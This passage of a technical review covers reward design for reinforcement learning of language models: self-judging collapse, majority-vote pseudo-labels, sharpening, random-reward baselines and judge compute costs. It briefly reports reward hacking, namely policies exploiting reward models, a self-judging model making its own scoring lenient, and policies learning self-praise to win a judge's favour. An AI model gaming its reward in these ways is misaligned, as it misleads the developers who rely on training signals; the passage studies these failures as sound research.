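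The team tested this on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as length limits and required keywords. The starting policy, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, scored 73.9%, but after 400 steps of training with its own verdicts as the reward, it scored 55.1%. Its verdicts had drifted toward "yes" for almost everything, which the team calls always-yes collapse.

Part of the problem is that a model tends to overrate the kind of response it finds easy to write. The other part comes from the shared parameters. If $R_\theta(y)$ is the reward that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$, the expected reward has the gradient

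$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}_y\big[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_y\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\big]$$

With a separate judge, only the first term exists, and the policy has to write responses that the judge already scores highly. When the policy and the judge are the same model, training can also raise the reward by making the judge's scoring more lenient. A comparison run that used the starting policy as an unchanging judge supports this account. After 200 steps, the trained model scored 73.8%, which means it had learned nothing useful but had not collapsed.

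Dash and colleagues stabilized self-judging by also training the judge on labeled examples and on its own clear verdicts, and by penalizing "yes" verdicts on responses that had failed some requirement. With eight verdicts per requirement, the policy reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a gain of 3 points. Because it uses labeled examples, the method now relies on some outside grading. A separate 120-billion-parameter judge raised the score to 84.0% after 200 steps, and a program that checked the requirements by rule raised it to 87.2%.

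Self-judging works better when checking is much easier than solving. He et al. used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model has to search for an expression that works, but it can check one with simple arithmetic. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to follow instructions improved from above 60% to above 80% with its own verdicts as the reward. An untuned version improved with only one of two judging prompts.

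### Wrong labels, mostly right rewards

A vote can choose the wrong label and still give most responses the reward they deserve. Suppose that a policy samples 64 answers to a hard question. Four agree on a wrong answer, two are right, and the other 58 are wrong in different ways, with no answer appearing more than three times:

| Answers | Number | Reward from the vote | Reward from an answer key |
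|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong majority | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Other wrong answers | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The label is wrong, but 58 of the 64 rewards, or 91%, match those the answer key would give. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern early in TTRL's training, when only 37% of the labels but 92% of the rewards were correct.

A share of correct rewards as high as 92% shows that most wrong answers went unrewarded, but it does not explain how the policy could learn anything from the example question. On that question, the false-positive rate is 4/62, or 6%, and the false-negative rate is 100%, so $J$ is about −0.06. GRPO gives each of the four majority answers an advantage of 3.87 and every other answer −0.26. Training therefore reinforces only the majority answer, which is wrong, and slightly discourages the two right answers along with the 58 scattered wrong ones.

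The share of rewards that are correct also depends on how many answers are possible. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 28 of 64 samples might choose the same wrong option, 16 the right one and 20 the other two. Only those last 20 samples, or 31%, then receive the correct reward. This may partly explain why TTRL gained so little on GPQA-Diamond.

Taking more samples makes a majority vote less likely to pick a wrong label by chance, but it doesn't help when the policy's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two cases. For a question with two possible answers, where the policy gives the right one with probability $q$, the paper shows that a vote among $m$ samples differs from the more likely answer with probability at most $e^{-2m(q-1/2)^2}$. At $q=0.7$,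 a vote among 65 samples is therefore wrong less than 1% of the time. At $q=0.3$, the more likely answer is the wrong one, and more samples make the vote more likely to choose it. The bound guarantees that the vote is wrong at least 74% of the time with 17 samples and more than 99% of the time with 65.

Wang and colleagues therefore make more cautious updates on questions where the vote is close. This matched or beat the best existing voting method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, but it cannot detect a decisive but wrong majority. Such majorities are common on hard tests. Gupta and Joshi report that *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a wrong majority on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions. The paper describes how training then rewards the popular wrong answer, whose share of the vote grows from round to round.

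### Sharpening and collapse

He and colleagues argue that this loop is all that self-generated rewards can do. They consider one question and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current policy. If a share $p$ of the policy's responses gives the majority answer, the best policy under the voting reward gives it with a share $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

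The odds of the majority answer grow by the same factor each round. With $\beta=1$, a share of 40% would become 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training takes one gradient step per round, which moves the share in the same direction but less far. As long as the majority answer stays the same and each step raises its share, the policy ends up giving that answer every time. The derivation doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. He et al. extend the argument to the certainty-based rewards, which also sharpen the policy's initial preferences.

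Their experiments on single questions mostly fit the theorem. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with a reward for certainty. In 22 cases the model only became more certain of its first answer, right or wrong, and in the other three the correctness of its answer changed.

On a full training set of about 17,000 problems, training on the voting reward at first matched, and sometimes beat, training on an answer key. Then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty strength and number of rollouts for five rewards. Nearly every setting ended in decline, and the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data.

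The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly and lasted through a full pass over the training data. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses very short, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewards that average entropy or log-probability over tokens led to repetition, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and raise the reward.

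How soon training collapsed also depended on the starting model. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a small Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training with an answer key. Because the test needs no labels, He and colleagues suggest using a short majority-voting run to choose which model to train.

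Small training sets were an exception. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did not collapse within 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 questions, but it did with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 questions held across three random seeds. Training on the 40 questions of a mathematics competition was also stable and raised accuracy on a different competition. After 100 steps of training on 32 questions chosen because the majority answer was wrong, accuracy on two other tests had improved, even though none of the labels was correct at that point.

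The proposed explanation is that a model can memorize 32 answers without changing its general behavior, and the policy did stay closer to its starting point than in larger runs. GRPO's arithmetic may also contribute, because a group of responses with equal rewards has no effect on training, and the responses to those few questions soon agreed with one another. Neither explanation accounts for the improvement on other tests.

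### Why wrong labels can cancel

TTRL raised the share of MATH-500 problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right from 66.4% to 85.2%, even though the theorem, which treats each question separately, implies that a policy should never do better than its own initial majority. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, use this result to argue for studying batches rather than individual questions.

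A training step adds up the gradients from many questions and updates one shared set of parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that question, and the other questions caused the rest. In the first batch of the main run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update from majority voting still increased the expected true reward on 82% of them.

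Let $G_{\text{key}}$ be the total gradient with the reference answers as labels and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the one with the majority answers. Any difference between them can be split into a part along $G_{\text{key}}$ and a part $E_\perp$ at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-s)\,G_{\text{key}} + E_\perp$$

The shrinkage $s$ makes the step shorter, like a lower learning rate. Only $E_\perp$ turns the policy in a different direction. Its length relative to $G_{\text{key}}$, called misdirection, satisfies

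$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{n_e^2}{n_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,c_e}{1+(B-1)\,c_g}$$

where $B$ is the number of questions in the batch and $\varepsilon$ the share with a wrong label. $n_g$ is the typical length of one question's answer-key gradient, and $n_e$ that of the sideways error from one wrong label. $c_g$ and $c_e$ measure how well the gradients, and the errors, of two different questions line up on average. At $c_e=0$, the errors point in unrelated directions and add up like the steps of a random walk, so their sum grows with the square root of the batch size. The answer-key gradients share a direction, so their sum eventually grows in proportion to the batch size and dominates.

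If half the labels are wrong, $n_e=n_g$, and $c_g=0.02$, misdirection from unrelated errors is 29% of the answer-key gradient with 256 questions and 10% with 2,560. If the errors are as aligned with each other as the gradients are, misdirection is 54% with 256 questions and 50% with 2,560, and it doesn't fall much further with larger batches.

Wilson and colleagues measured these quantities on Qwen3-4B-Base. Answer-key gradients from two questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.022 where the majority answer was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the voting errors, the averages were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward.

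They then compared whole updates. Even two answer-key updates differ if they come from different questions, so the team split the questions into halves and measured how closely the answer-key updates from the two halves agree. Updates from voting can at best match that level of agreement. The last column below corrects for the noise of sampling questions and estimates the cosine in a very large batch. This estimate can exceed 1 by chance.

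| Model | Key against key | Vote against key | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

The comparison covers only questions that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't, because the others have no answer-key gradient. Voting can still produce an update on a question the policy never solves. For Qwen3-4B-Base, including such questions left the corrected cosine at 0.99 but raised misdirection in the actual batch from 0.43 to 0.75.

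The controls test whether the pattern of errors matters more than their number. All of them use the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Reward | Rewards that differ from the answer key | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key, flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Answer key, flipped by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Answer key, flipped by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | – | 0.97 |
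| Learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Length of the response | – | −0.42 |

Length-based flips reject the longest right answers and accept the shortest wrong ones. At the same error rate, they ruin the update, while random flips leave its direction unchanged. This extends the earlier result, that random errors only multiply the signal by $J$, to errors that vary with the question.

Self-certainty favors the same kind of response on every question, and its cosine was correspondingly lower. The drop is small here but larger on the two Llama models, where the cosine was 0.76 and 0.79. A high cosine at the start of training may not predict how well a reward works later. The reward model's cosine was 0.98, but policies have many times learned to exploit reward models by moving toward responses that were rare when training began.

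### How both accounts can hold

He and colleagues describe where training ends, while Wilson and colleagues describe the direction of individual steps near its beginning, so their measurements hardly overlap. Wilson and colleagues tracked the errors in a run of 26 steps that used fewer than a quarter of its 29,000 questions, so the policy saw each question at most once. In the experiments by He and colleagues, majority voting also kept working through the first pass over the data.

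Each paper also contains evidence for the other's mechanism. He et al. trained a model on six separate problems where the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong. The model became more confident in its wrong answers to those problems but began to solve two others it had previously got wrong. Wilson et al. found the same kind of transfer on the hardest MATH-500 problems. Of 66 problems with a wrong majority before training, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps of training with voting, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

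Signs of sharpening appear in the short runs too. Over the voting run, the gap between the voting reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points, while in the answer-key run it stayed at 9 to 10. The errors of different steps were also slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the answer key, and their sum grew slightly faster than a random walk. Nine steps are too few to show whether this leads to collapse after a thousand, but it plausibly could, especially if training keeps repeating the same questions. Repetition alone isn't enough to cause collapse, since the runs on 32 questions stayed stable.

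Answer-key training still ended ahead. On MATH-500 after 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues measured these gains over the starting model:

| Accuracy measured on | Voting | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| One response | +23.7 points | +26.2 points |
| Majority of 64 responses | +2.6 points | +9.9 points |

Training with voting achieved nine tenths of the answer key's gain in single-response accuracy and about a quarter of its gain in majority-vote accuracy. This is close to what sharpening predicts. Most of the improvement comes from the model giving on its first attempt an answer that a vote would already have found. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly reduce the gap between voting and the answer key, so misdirection within a step is probably not the main cause of the gap.

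Results from longer or larger runs vary more. In the published comparisons that Wilson and colleagues collected, training with voting rewards achieved 55% to 100% of the gain from training with an answer key when both used the same questions. The lowest figure came from the largest model, Qwen3-14B-Base.

The labels also need updating as the policy changes. At step 20, the untrained model's votes were right almost as often as the current policy's (33% against 35% of questions), but they produced only 63% of the update the answer key would have given, compared with 98% for the current policy's votes. Fixed votes can be enough for other tasks. In the abstention study, the untrained model's own vote did about as well as the answer key.

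### Losses that the average hides

Sharpening can raise average accuracy while removing abilities. Suppose a policy solves one problem 60% of the time and another 20% of the time, and voting pushes the first to 100% and the second to zero. The average rises from 40% to 50%, but the policy can no longer solve the second problem, however many attempts it gets. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which training by majority vote removed the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and added it for only 0.7%, while accuracy on single attempts stayed flat or rose. A higher average can also reflect a narrow gain. In an audio study they cite, about two thirds of the improvement came from a single phoneme template (phonemes are the sounds that make up speech).

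Hard science questions are a likely place for such losses. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 answers from two small models to each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. There was no training, so the results show only what labels a vote would supply:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one answer | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of the majority of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
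| Questions on which voting lowers accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy of the majority where agreement is highest | 52.5% | 28.6% |

The majority answer was wrong on nearly two thirds of the questions. Voting still raised the average slightly, because it improved results a lot on a minority of questions and worsened them on most of the others. High agreement did not protect against wrong majority answers, and for the Llama model the majority answer was less accurate where agreement was highest than where it was lowest.

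Bahuguna also measured how strongly Qwen2.5-7B preferred its chosen option over the next best when it answered. Across the whole test, this preference was very strong about 6 percentage points more often for right answers than for wrong ones, but there was no detectable difference between right and wrong answers to the same question. GRPO compares only answers to the same question, so on this test a reward for confidence in the final answer would carry almost no information about correctness. Rewards that average confidence over the whole response might do better, but in this study most of that average reflected how fluent the text was.

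### Random rewards and the baselines a claim needs

A rising score is weak evidence that a self-generated reward works if a meaningless reward also raises the score. For example, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, though those gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

A random reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so its average update should be zero. Wilson and colleagues measured its gradients and found no agreement with the answer key at any batch size. Gupta and Joshi describe three explanations for the gains from random rewards.

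GRPO's clipping can make the policy drift toward what it already tends to do, because it limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If the limit is 1.2, training can raise a token's probability from 0.010 to only 0.012 before clipping stops it. A token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, since that ratio is only 1.11. Upward and downward pushes then no longer balance. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tends to reason in a style that resembles computer code, which happens to help it with mathematics.

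Another explanation is test contamination. If the model had already seen many of the MATH-500 problems, training may have helped it recall the answers. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third explanation is that the effect depends on the model's strength. Its proponents calculate that clipping is too weak to provide a learning signal, and they also found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family.

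The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so their results are not conclusive. Clipping and contamination could also work together. Clipping can strengthen a habit even when the reward carries no information about correctness, and that habit may produce right answers on an old test because the model saw the test's questions in training.

Gupta and Joshi recommend several controls for work on imperfect rewards. Together with two comparisons that the results on voting call for, they make up the following list:

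| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Random rewards, same model and settings | Whether the gain needs any information about correctness |
| Reward for format alone | Whether the model only learned to present its answer properly |
| The starting model's majority vote | Whether training found answers that voting would not have found |
| Reference answers on the same questions | How much the missing labels cost |
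| Another model family, and tests newer than the model | Whether the gain depends on one model's habits or on memorized questions |
| Results for each problem, and accuracy over many attempts | Whether the model lost the ability to solve some problems |

Much of TTRL's 36.7-point gain with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 may have little to do with voting, because random rewards raised the same model's score on that test by 21.4 points. Llama-3.1-8B's 15.1-point gain on the test is smaller but better evidence that voting helps, because random rewards did little for Llama models.

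## What each reward costs in computing time and memory

A common argument for rewards that need no second model, such as a majority vote, is that they use fewer computing resources. Zhang and colleagues report that training with Latent-GRPO ran about twice as fast as training with a judge. The saving depends on how much text the judge reads and writes for each rollout, how much memory it occupies and how long the rest of the system waits for it. A judge may also have to be trained once before use, and an outside provider may charge fees for running it.

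### One training step

Most of the computing time goes into reading and writing tokens. Suppose a step has $n$ rollouts, and the grader makes $c$ calls per rollout, each of which reads $R$ tokens and writes $W$. Grading then takes

$$T = n\,c\left(\frac{R}{v_{\text{read}}}+\frac{W}{v_{\text{write}}}\right)$$

seconds of work on one graphics processor (GPU), where $v_{\text{read}}$ and $v_{\text{write}}$ are the numbers of tokens per second that the GPU can read and write with that model. Reading is faster because a model processes the tokens of an existing text together but has to generate new ones one after another. Both speeds fall roughly in proportion to the model's size.

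*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) used 120 questions per step and 8 rollouts per question. The example below uses the same numbers, so $n = 960$. All the other inputs are assumptions. An answer has 2,000 tokens, and the question, reference answer and instructions add 400. The policy has 8 billion parameters and, per GPU, processes 24,000 input tokens per second and generates 4,000 output tokens per second. The judge has 32 billion parameters and runs at a quarter of those speeds. Generating the rollouts then takes 960 × 2,000 / 4,000 = 480 GPU-seconds. If updating the policy takes another 240, the step needs 720 GPU-seconds excluding grading, or 90 seconds on eight GPUs.

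| Reward | Tokens read per rollout | Tokens written per rollout | GPU-seconds for grading | Added to the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Majority vote among the same 8 rollouts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Majority vote with 8 extra samples per question | 0 | 2,000 | 480 | 67% |
| Policy's probability of the reference answer | 2,400 | 0 | 96 | 13% |
| Second pass by the policy | 400 | 600 | 160 | 22% |
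| Judge that writes only a verdict | 2,400 | 10 | 394 | 55% |
| Judge that writes 500 tokens of reasoning | 2,400 | 500 | 864 | 120% |

A checker that compares short answers runs on an ordinary processor and adds almost no computing time or memory use. Running a test suite or checking a formal proof can take much longer. A majority vote requires extra sampling unless it uses only the rollouts the policy trains on. TTRL samples twice as many responses as it trains on, so it corresponds to the third row.

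Grading with a rubric takes much more computing time if the judge needs a separate call for each criterion. With 11.6 criteria, the average in Plesner and colleagues' cost test, grading in the example would take about 4,600 GPU-seconds, more than six times as much as the rest of the step. The judge reads the same answer again on every call, and there are two easy ways to reduce this repetition. Putting up to three criteria in one call reduced the average to 4.3 calls in that test, which would bring the example down to about 1,700 GPU-seconds. The serving software can also store the intermediate results for the part of the prompt that all calls share. If each further criterion then adds only 50 new tokens, the 11.6 calls would take about 600 GPU-seconds.

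### Memory, waiting and fees

At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter judge occupies 64 GB, most of the 80 GB on an Nvidia H100, a common GPU for training. The rest has to hold the text the judge is processing. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, uses about 4 billion, so it runs nearly as fast as a small model but still needs 52 GB of memory.

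Developers therefore often give a judge its own GPU. Setting one aside makes the rest of training take 14% longer with eight GPUs and twice as long with two. In the worked step, one GPU would not be enough for the judge, which would take at least 394 seconds to grade what the other seven GPUs produce in 103 seconds.

With a provider's API, developers need no GPUs of their own to run the grader, but the provider charges fees and limits the number of calls. At 4.3 calls per rollout, the step above makes about 4,100 calls. At an assumed limit of 1,000 calls per minute, it would spend 90 seconds on other work and then wait more than four minutes for rewards. Li and colleagues warn that such limits can more than double training time, but they report no measurement. Plesner and colleagues could not complete some of their runs because of unstable APIs and grading costs.

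Fees vary much more than computing time. A run of 100 such steps produces 96,000 rollouts. At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded, grading them would cost about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6 judging one criterion per call, and $43 with Gemma 4 26B judging up to three. Opus used 3.9 times as many tokens, and each token cost about 76 times as much.

When Plesner and colleagues ran Gemma on their own hardware, grading took 0.51 seconds of H100 time per rollout, or about 14 GPU-hours for the whole run. It is hard to tell how much this adds to the GPU time for training. The paper lists about 24 GPU-hours for training an 8-billion-parameter policy, so grading would add more than half. But it also gives a total of 1,415 hours on eight-GPU machines, which is almost 250 GPU-hours for each of the 46 completed runs it reports. By that figure, grading would add less than 6%. The total may include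 unfinished runs, so the true share probably lies between the two.

### Measured overheads

Second-stage models that re-check a rule checker's rejections add little computing time because they skip most accepted answers. TinyV adds 6% to the time of a training step. The hybrid verifier that Huang and colleagues tested adds 25.7% to training time, although both second-stage models have 1.5 billion parameters. One likely reason is that the hybrid verifier's model writes out its reasoning, which is slow.

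The added time from Vision-SR1's second pass, in which the policy answers again from its own description of the image, is in the same range. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 steps on eight GPUs took Li and colleagues about 10.5 hours with ordinary GRPO and 13 hours with the second pass, an increase of 24%. They describe the increase as "roughly 20%" in one place and 10–15% in another.

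Li and colleagues present the second pass as needing fewer computing resources than an outside judge, but they did not time a judge. Setting aside one of the eight GPUs for a judge would have lengthened training from 10.5 hours to 12, still less than the 13 hours it took with the second pass. This assumes that one GPU could grade answers as fast as the other seven produced them, which is realistic only for a small judge or short verdicts. The second pass saves memory and avoids running a second model, but it doesn't always save time.

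The largest measured saving comes from a task with many judge calls. *DecomposeRL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to check a claim against a document by asking and answering smaller questions, and used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge the result. For a response with three questions, the reward needs about 13 judge calls. One tests whether the answers together lead to the right verdict, three repeat this test with one answer removed, and nine check the individual questions and answers.

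Roy Dipta and colleagues then replaced the judge with eight small classifiers built on a shared encoder of about 400 million parameters:

| | 32B judge | Small classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of training | 120 | 48 |
| H100 GPUs | 2 | 1 |
| GPU-hours | 240 | 48 |
| Average accuracy on nine familiar benchmarks | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| CoverBench (not used in training) | 62.5% | 61.0% |
| LLM-AggreFact (its training split was used) | 77.0% | 76.4% |

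The fivefold saving came from training finishing 2.5 times as fast and no longer needing a second GPU for the judge. Total GPU time per rollout fell from about 10 GPU-seconds to 2. The saving may be somewhat smaller than the table shows, because the paper elsewhere reports that a run with the large judge took about 48 hours on four GPUs, or about 192 GPU-hours.

Training the classifiers took another 24 GPU-hours. Including this, the first run takes 72 GPU-hours instead of 240, and later runs take 48. But the classifiers were trained on verdicts from the large judge in earlier work, and the 24 GPU-hours do not include the computing time used to produce those verdicts. A team without such verdicts would have to generate them first.

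Roy Dipta and colleagues also saved the large judge's replies on disk, so an identical prompt gets the same reward without a new call. This helps when a run restarts after a crash, but less during normal training, because the policy rarely writes exactly the same text twice.

### Grading agents

*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) timed 7,680 rollouts in which an agent tried to repair software by reading files and running commands. The agent took 2,308 seconds on average, and grading took between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on the source of the reward. The slowest grader was the paper's own judge, a 9-billion-parameter model that searches the code for evidence before giving a verdict, which took 7.2% of the total time per rollout. These are elapsed times, so they don't measure how much GPU capacity the judge used.

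The usual alternative is to run tests, which need a working environment for every code repository. Setting these up takes engineering work that measurements of training time don't include, and many private or old repositories have no usable tests. Dockerless needs no such environment to grade a rollout, but it needs a reference solution, and Zeng and colleagues used test results to train it. The agent trained with its reward solved 62.0%, 50.0% and 35.2% of the problems on three benchmarks, compared with 62.4%, 51.3% and 35.7% when trained with rewards from real tests.

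Judging takes a larger share of the time for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, because the judge has to process many screenshots. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a 9-billion-parameter judge for such agents and measured the time per round of interaction. When the judge started only after the agent had finished, a round took 58.5 seconds on average, of which 18.3 seconds were overhead, mostly waiting for the judge.

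The judge can do much of its work before the task ends. For each action, it writes a short note on what the agent clicked and how the screen changed. Wan and colleagues ran this step during the rollout, while the agent's GPUs were idle waiting for the software to carry out the next actions, so only the final verdict had to wait for the end. The overhead fell to 7.9 seconds and the round to 48.8 seconds, a reduction of 16.6%.

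The notes also save memory. With 52 screenshots, the judge's largest request had about 12,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 and 80,000 for two other judges that put more of the images into one prompt.

### How cheap a judge can be

In the formula, a smaller judge is an easy way to reduce computing time and memory, but it may also give worse rewards. Plesner and colleagues tested this trade-off by training Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics. They screened 52 judges and used 12 in training. Three frontier models, which were too expensive to use for training rewards, then graded the trained models.

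When the 8-billion-parameter policy was trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge, it scored on average within 1.0 point of the result with the best judge and achieved 95% of the available improvement over the untrained model. Gemma 4 26B cost 98.8% less per graded answer than the frontier models. The cheapest judge that agreed with the frontier models on at least 80% of the criteria cost 99.7% less, but the policy trained with it scored 2.7 points below the result with the best judge and achieved 82% of the available improvement.

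Averages over all the tasks hide large differences between judges. These are the results on HealthBench, with a mixture of hard and easier questions:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with frontier models | Score of the 8B policy | Score of the 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.46 | – |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78% | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 0.42 | 0.33 |
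| GPT oss 20B | 84% | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 235B | 77% | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| LFM2 24B | 49% | 0.34 | 0.03 |

LFM2 24B was nearly useless as a judge, since its precision, recall and agreement imply a $J$ of about 0.08. When it supplied the rewards, the smallest policy's answers shrank to about one token. The other failure is more worrying for anyone who chooses a judge by its agreement rate. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 235B agreed with the frontier models about equally often and had similar values of $J$, about 0.57 and 0.60, yet one ruined the policy and the other improved it. Plesner and colleagues could not explain the collapse. It fits the earlier finding that the kind of error matters more than the overall rate, but they did not test this.

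The title's claim that a cheap verifier is good enough needs some qualification. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, so a developer who chooses a verifier before training should probably expect a larger gap than Gemma's 1.0 points. They did not repeat runs under controlled conditions, so differences of a few points are uncertain. Their cost comparison with frontier judges also doesn't show that training with one would produce the same policy. The average gaps apply only to the 8-billion-parameter policy. On the mixed HealthBench questions, training with GPT oss 20B left both smaller policies slightly worse than before.

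*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an even smaller judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and a linear classifier turns its internal state at the last token into a probability that the answer meets the criterion, so the model never has to write a verdict. Only the classifier needs training, and it was trained on 3,766 GPT-4o verdicts that cost about $2.43.

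This method recovers information that small models fail to express in words. Agreement with GPT-4o was measured by macro-F1, which averages performance on "yes" and "no" verdicts equally, so ignoring either one lowers the score. On a fixed set of science answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.443 when it wrote its verdicts and 0.835 with the classifier. An 8-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdicts scored 0.609.

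Xie and colleagues then trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with each judge:

| | 1.7B classifier | 8B judge that writes verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Total judge time | 2.33 hours | 24.98 hours |
| Elapsed training time | 8 h 52 min | 11 h 12 min |
| Policy's rubric score (0.232 before training) | 0.643 | 0.594 |

The classifier used about a tenth as much computing time as the judge. The difference in model size explains a factor of nearly five, and the rest is probably because the classifier processes text without generating any. But elapsed time fell by only 21%, because many judge calls ran in parallel and the policy still had to generate answers and update its parameters.

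The higher score is weaker evidence for the small classifier than it seems, because GPT-4o both labeled the classifier's training data and graded the final policies. Unlike the 8-billion-parameter judge, the classifier had therefore learned to imitate the grader. In a blind comparison, people preferred the policy trained with the classifier to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions, which confirms that training helped. They did not compare it with the policy trained with the larger judge.

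Larger classifiers of the same type agreed better with GPT-4o but produced worse policies. The policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter version scored 0.588, and the one trained with the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger classifiers gave many rollouts close to the maximum score, which left GRPO little difference to learn from. Using a smaller classifier, with 0.6 billion parameters, did not help either, and its policy scored 0.562.

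### When the cost decides

A judge's computing needs matter most when the policy's answers are short, each answer requires many judge calls, and the judge is larger than the policy. All three were true of DecomposeRL, which spent most of its computing time on grading. A team in that position can often train several policies with a small judge in the computing time it would take to train one with a large judge.

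If the judge has to read the whole rollout, longer rollouts increase its work as well as the policy's, so grading does not necessarily become a minor part of the computation. In the worked step, doubling the answer length to 4,000 tokens only lowers the share that a verdict-only judge adds from 55% to 50%. Training itself can lengthen answers. On the legal and financial tasks of Plesner and colleagues, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the limit of 5,000, which increases the compute needed to generate and grade them.

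Grading takes a small share of the total time when the rollout is long but leaves the judge little to read, or when the agent spends most of its time waiting for other software. Both are true of Dockerless, which judges the final code change after the agent has worked for up to 150 turns. An instant judge would shorten a rollout by at most 7.2%, so accuracy is a better basis than speed for choosing the judge.

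The choice between judges that are already cheap should also be based on accuracy. For a run of 96,000 rollouts, GPT oss 20B would cost about $8 and Gemma 4 26B $43. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with GPT oss 20B scored 8 points lower on the mixed HealthBench questions than the one trained with Gemma 4 26B. Training that policy would cost $72 even at the lower estimate of 24 GPU-hours, assuming $3 per GPU-hour, so a single failed run would cost more than the $35 saved on grading.

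## When an external grader is still needed, and how much of one

A small judge can run on little compute and an answer checker needs almost none, but on some tasks neither has anything reliable to check. A question may have no single correct answer, the policy's most common answer may be wrong, a correct answer may rest on bad reasoning, or a requirement may be too vague to write as a rule. In most of these cases, developers can keep the checker and add outside grading only where it fails.

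### Answers with no single correct form

Rules can grade many answers that look open-ended, if the rule fits the answer's format. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on 600,000 questions from 59 datasets, ranging from charts and mathematics to captions. The training software sends each question to one of ten reward functions, nine of which are programs. Some programs return 1 or 0, for example for a number or an option letter, and others give partial credit. When the model draws boxes around objects, the program pairs them with the true boxes and scores the overlap. When the model operates a web page, the program counts how many fields of the action are correct.

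The tenth function is a judge, Qwen3-32B, which scores captions and other open-ended responses from 1 to 10, using a reference answer if there is one. It is prompted to give lower scores to responses that contain self-praise, which policies have learned to produce when a judge rewarded it.

With these rewards, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score over 30 benchmarks rose from 52.4 to 57.2, while supervised fine-tuning on Vero's data gave only 52.8. Sarch and colleagues report that routing by task also beat simpler reward designs. This is plausible because a rule that compares strings would reject nearly every good caption and any box that is one pixel off.

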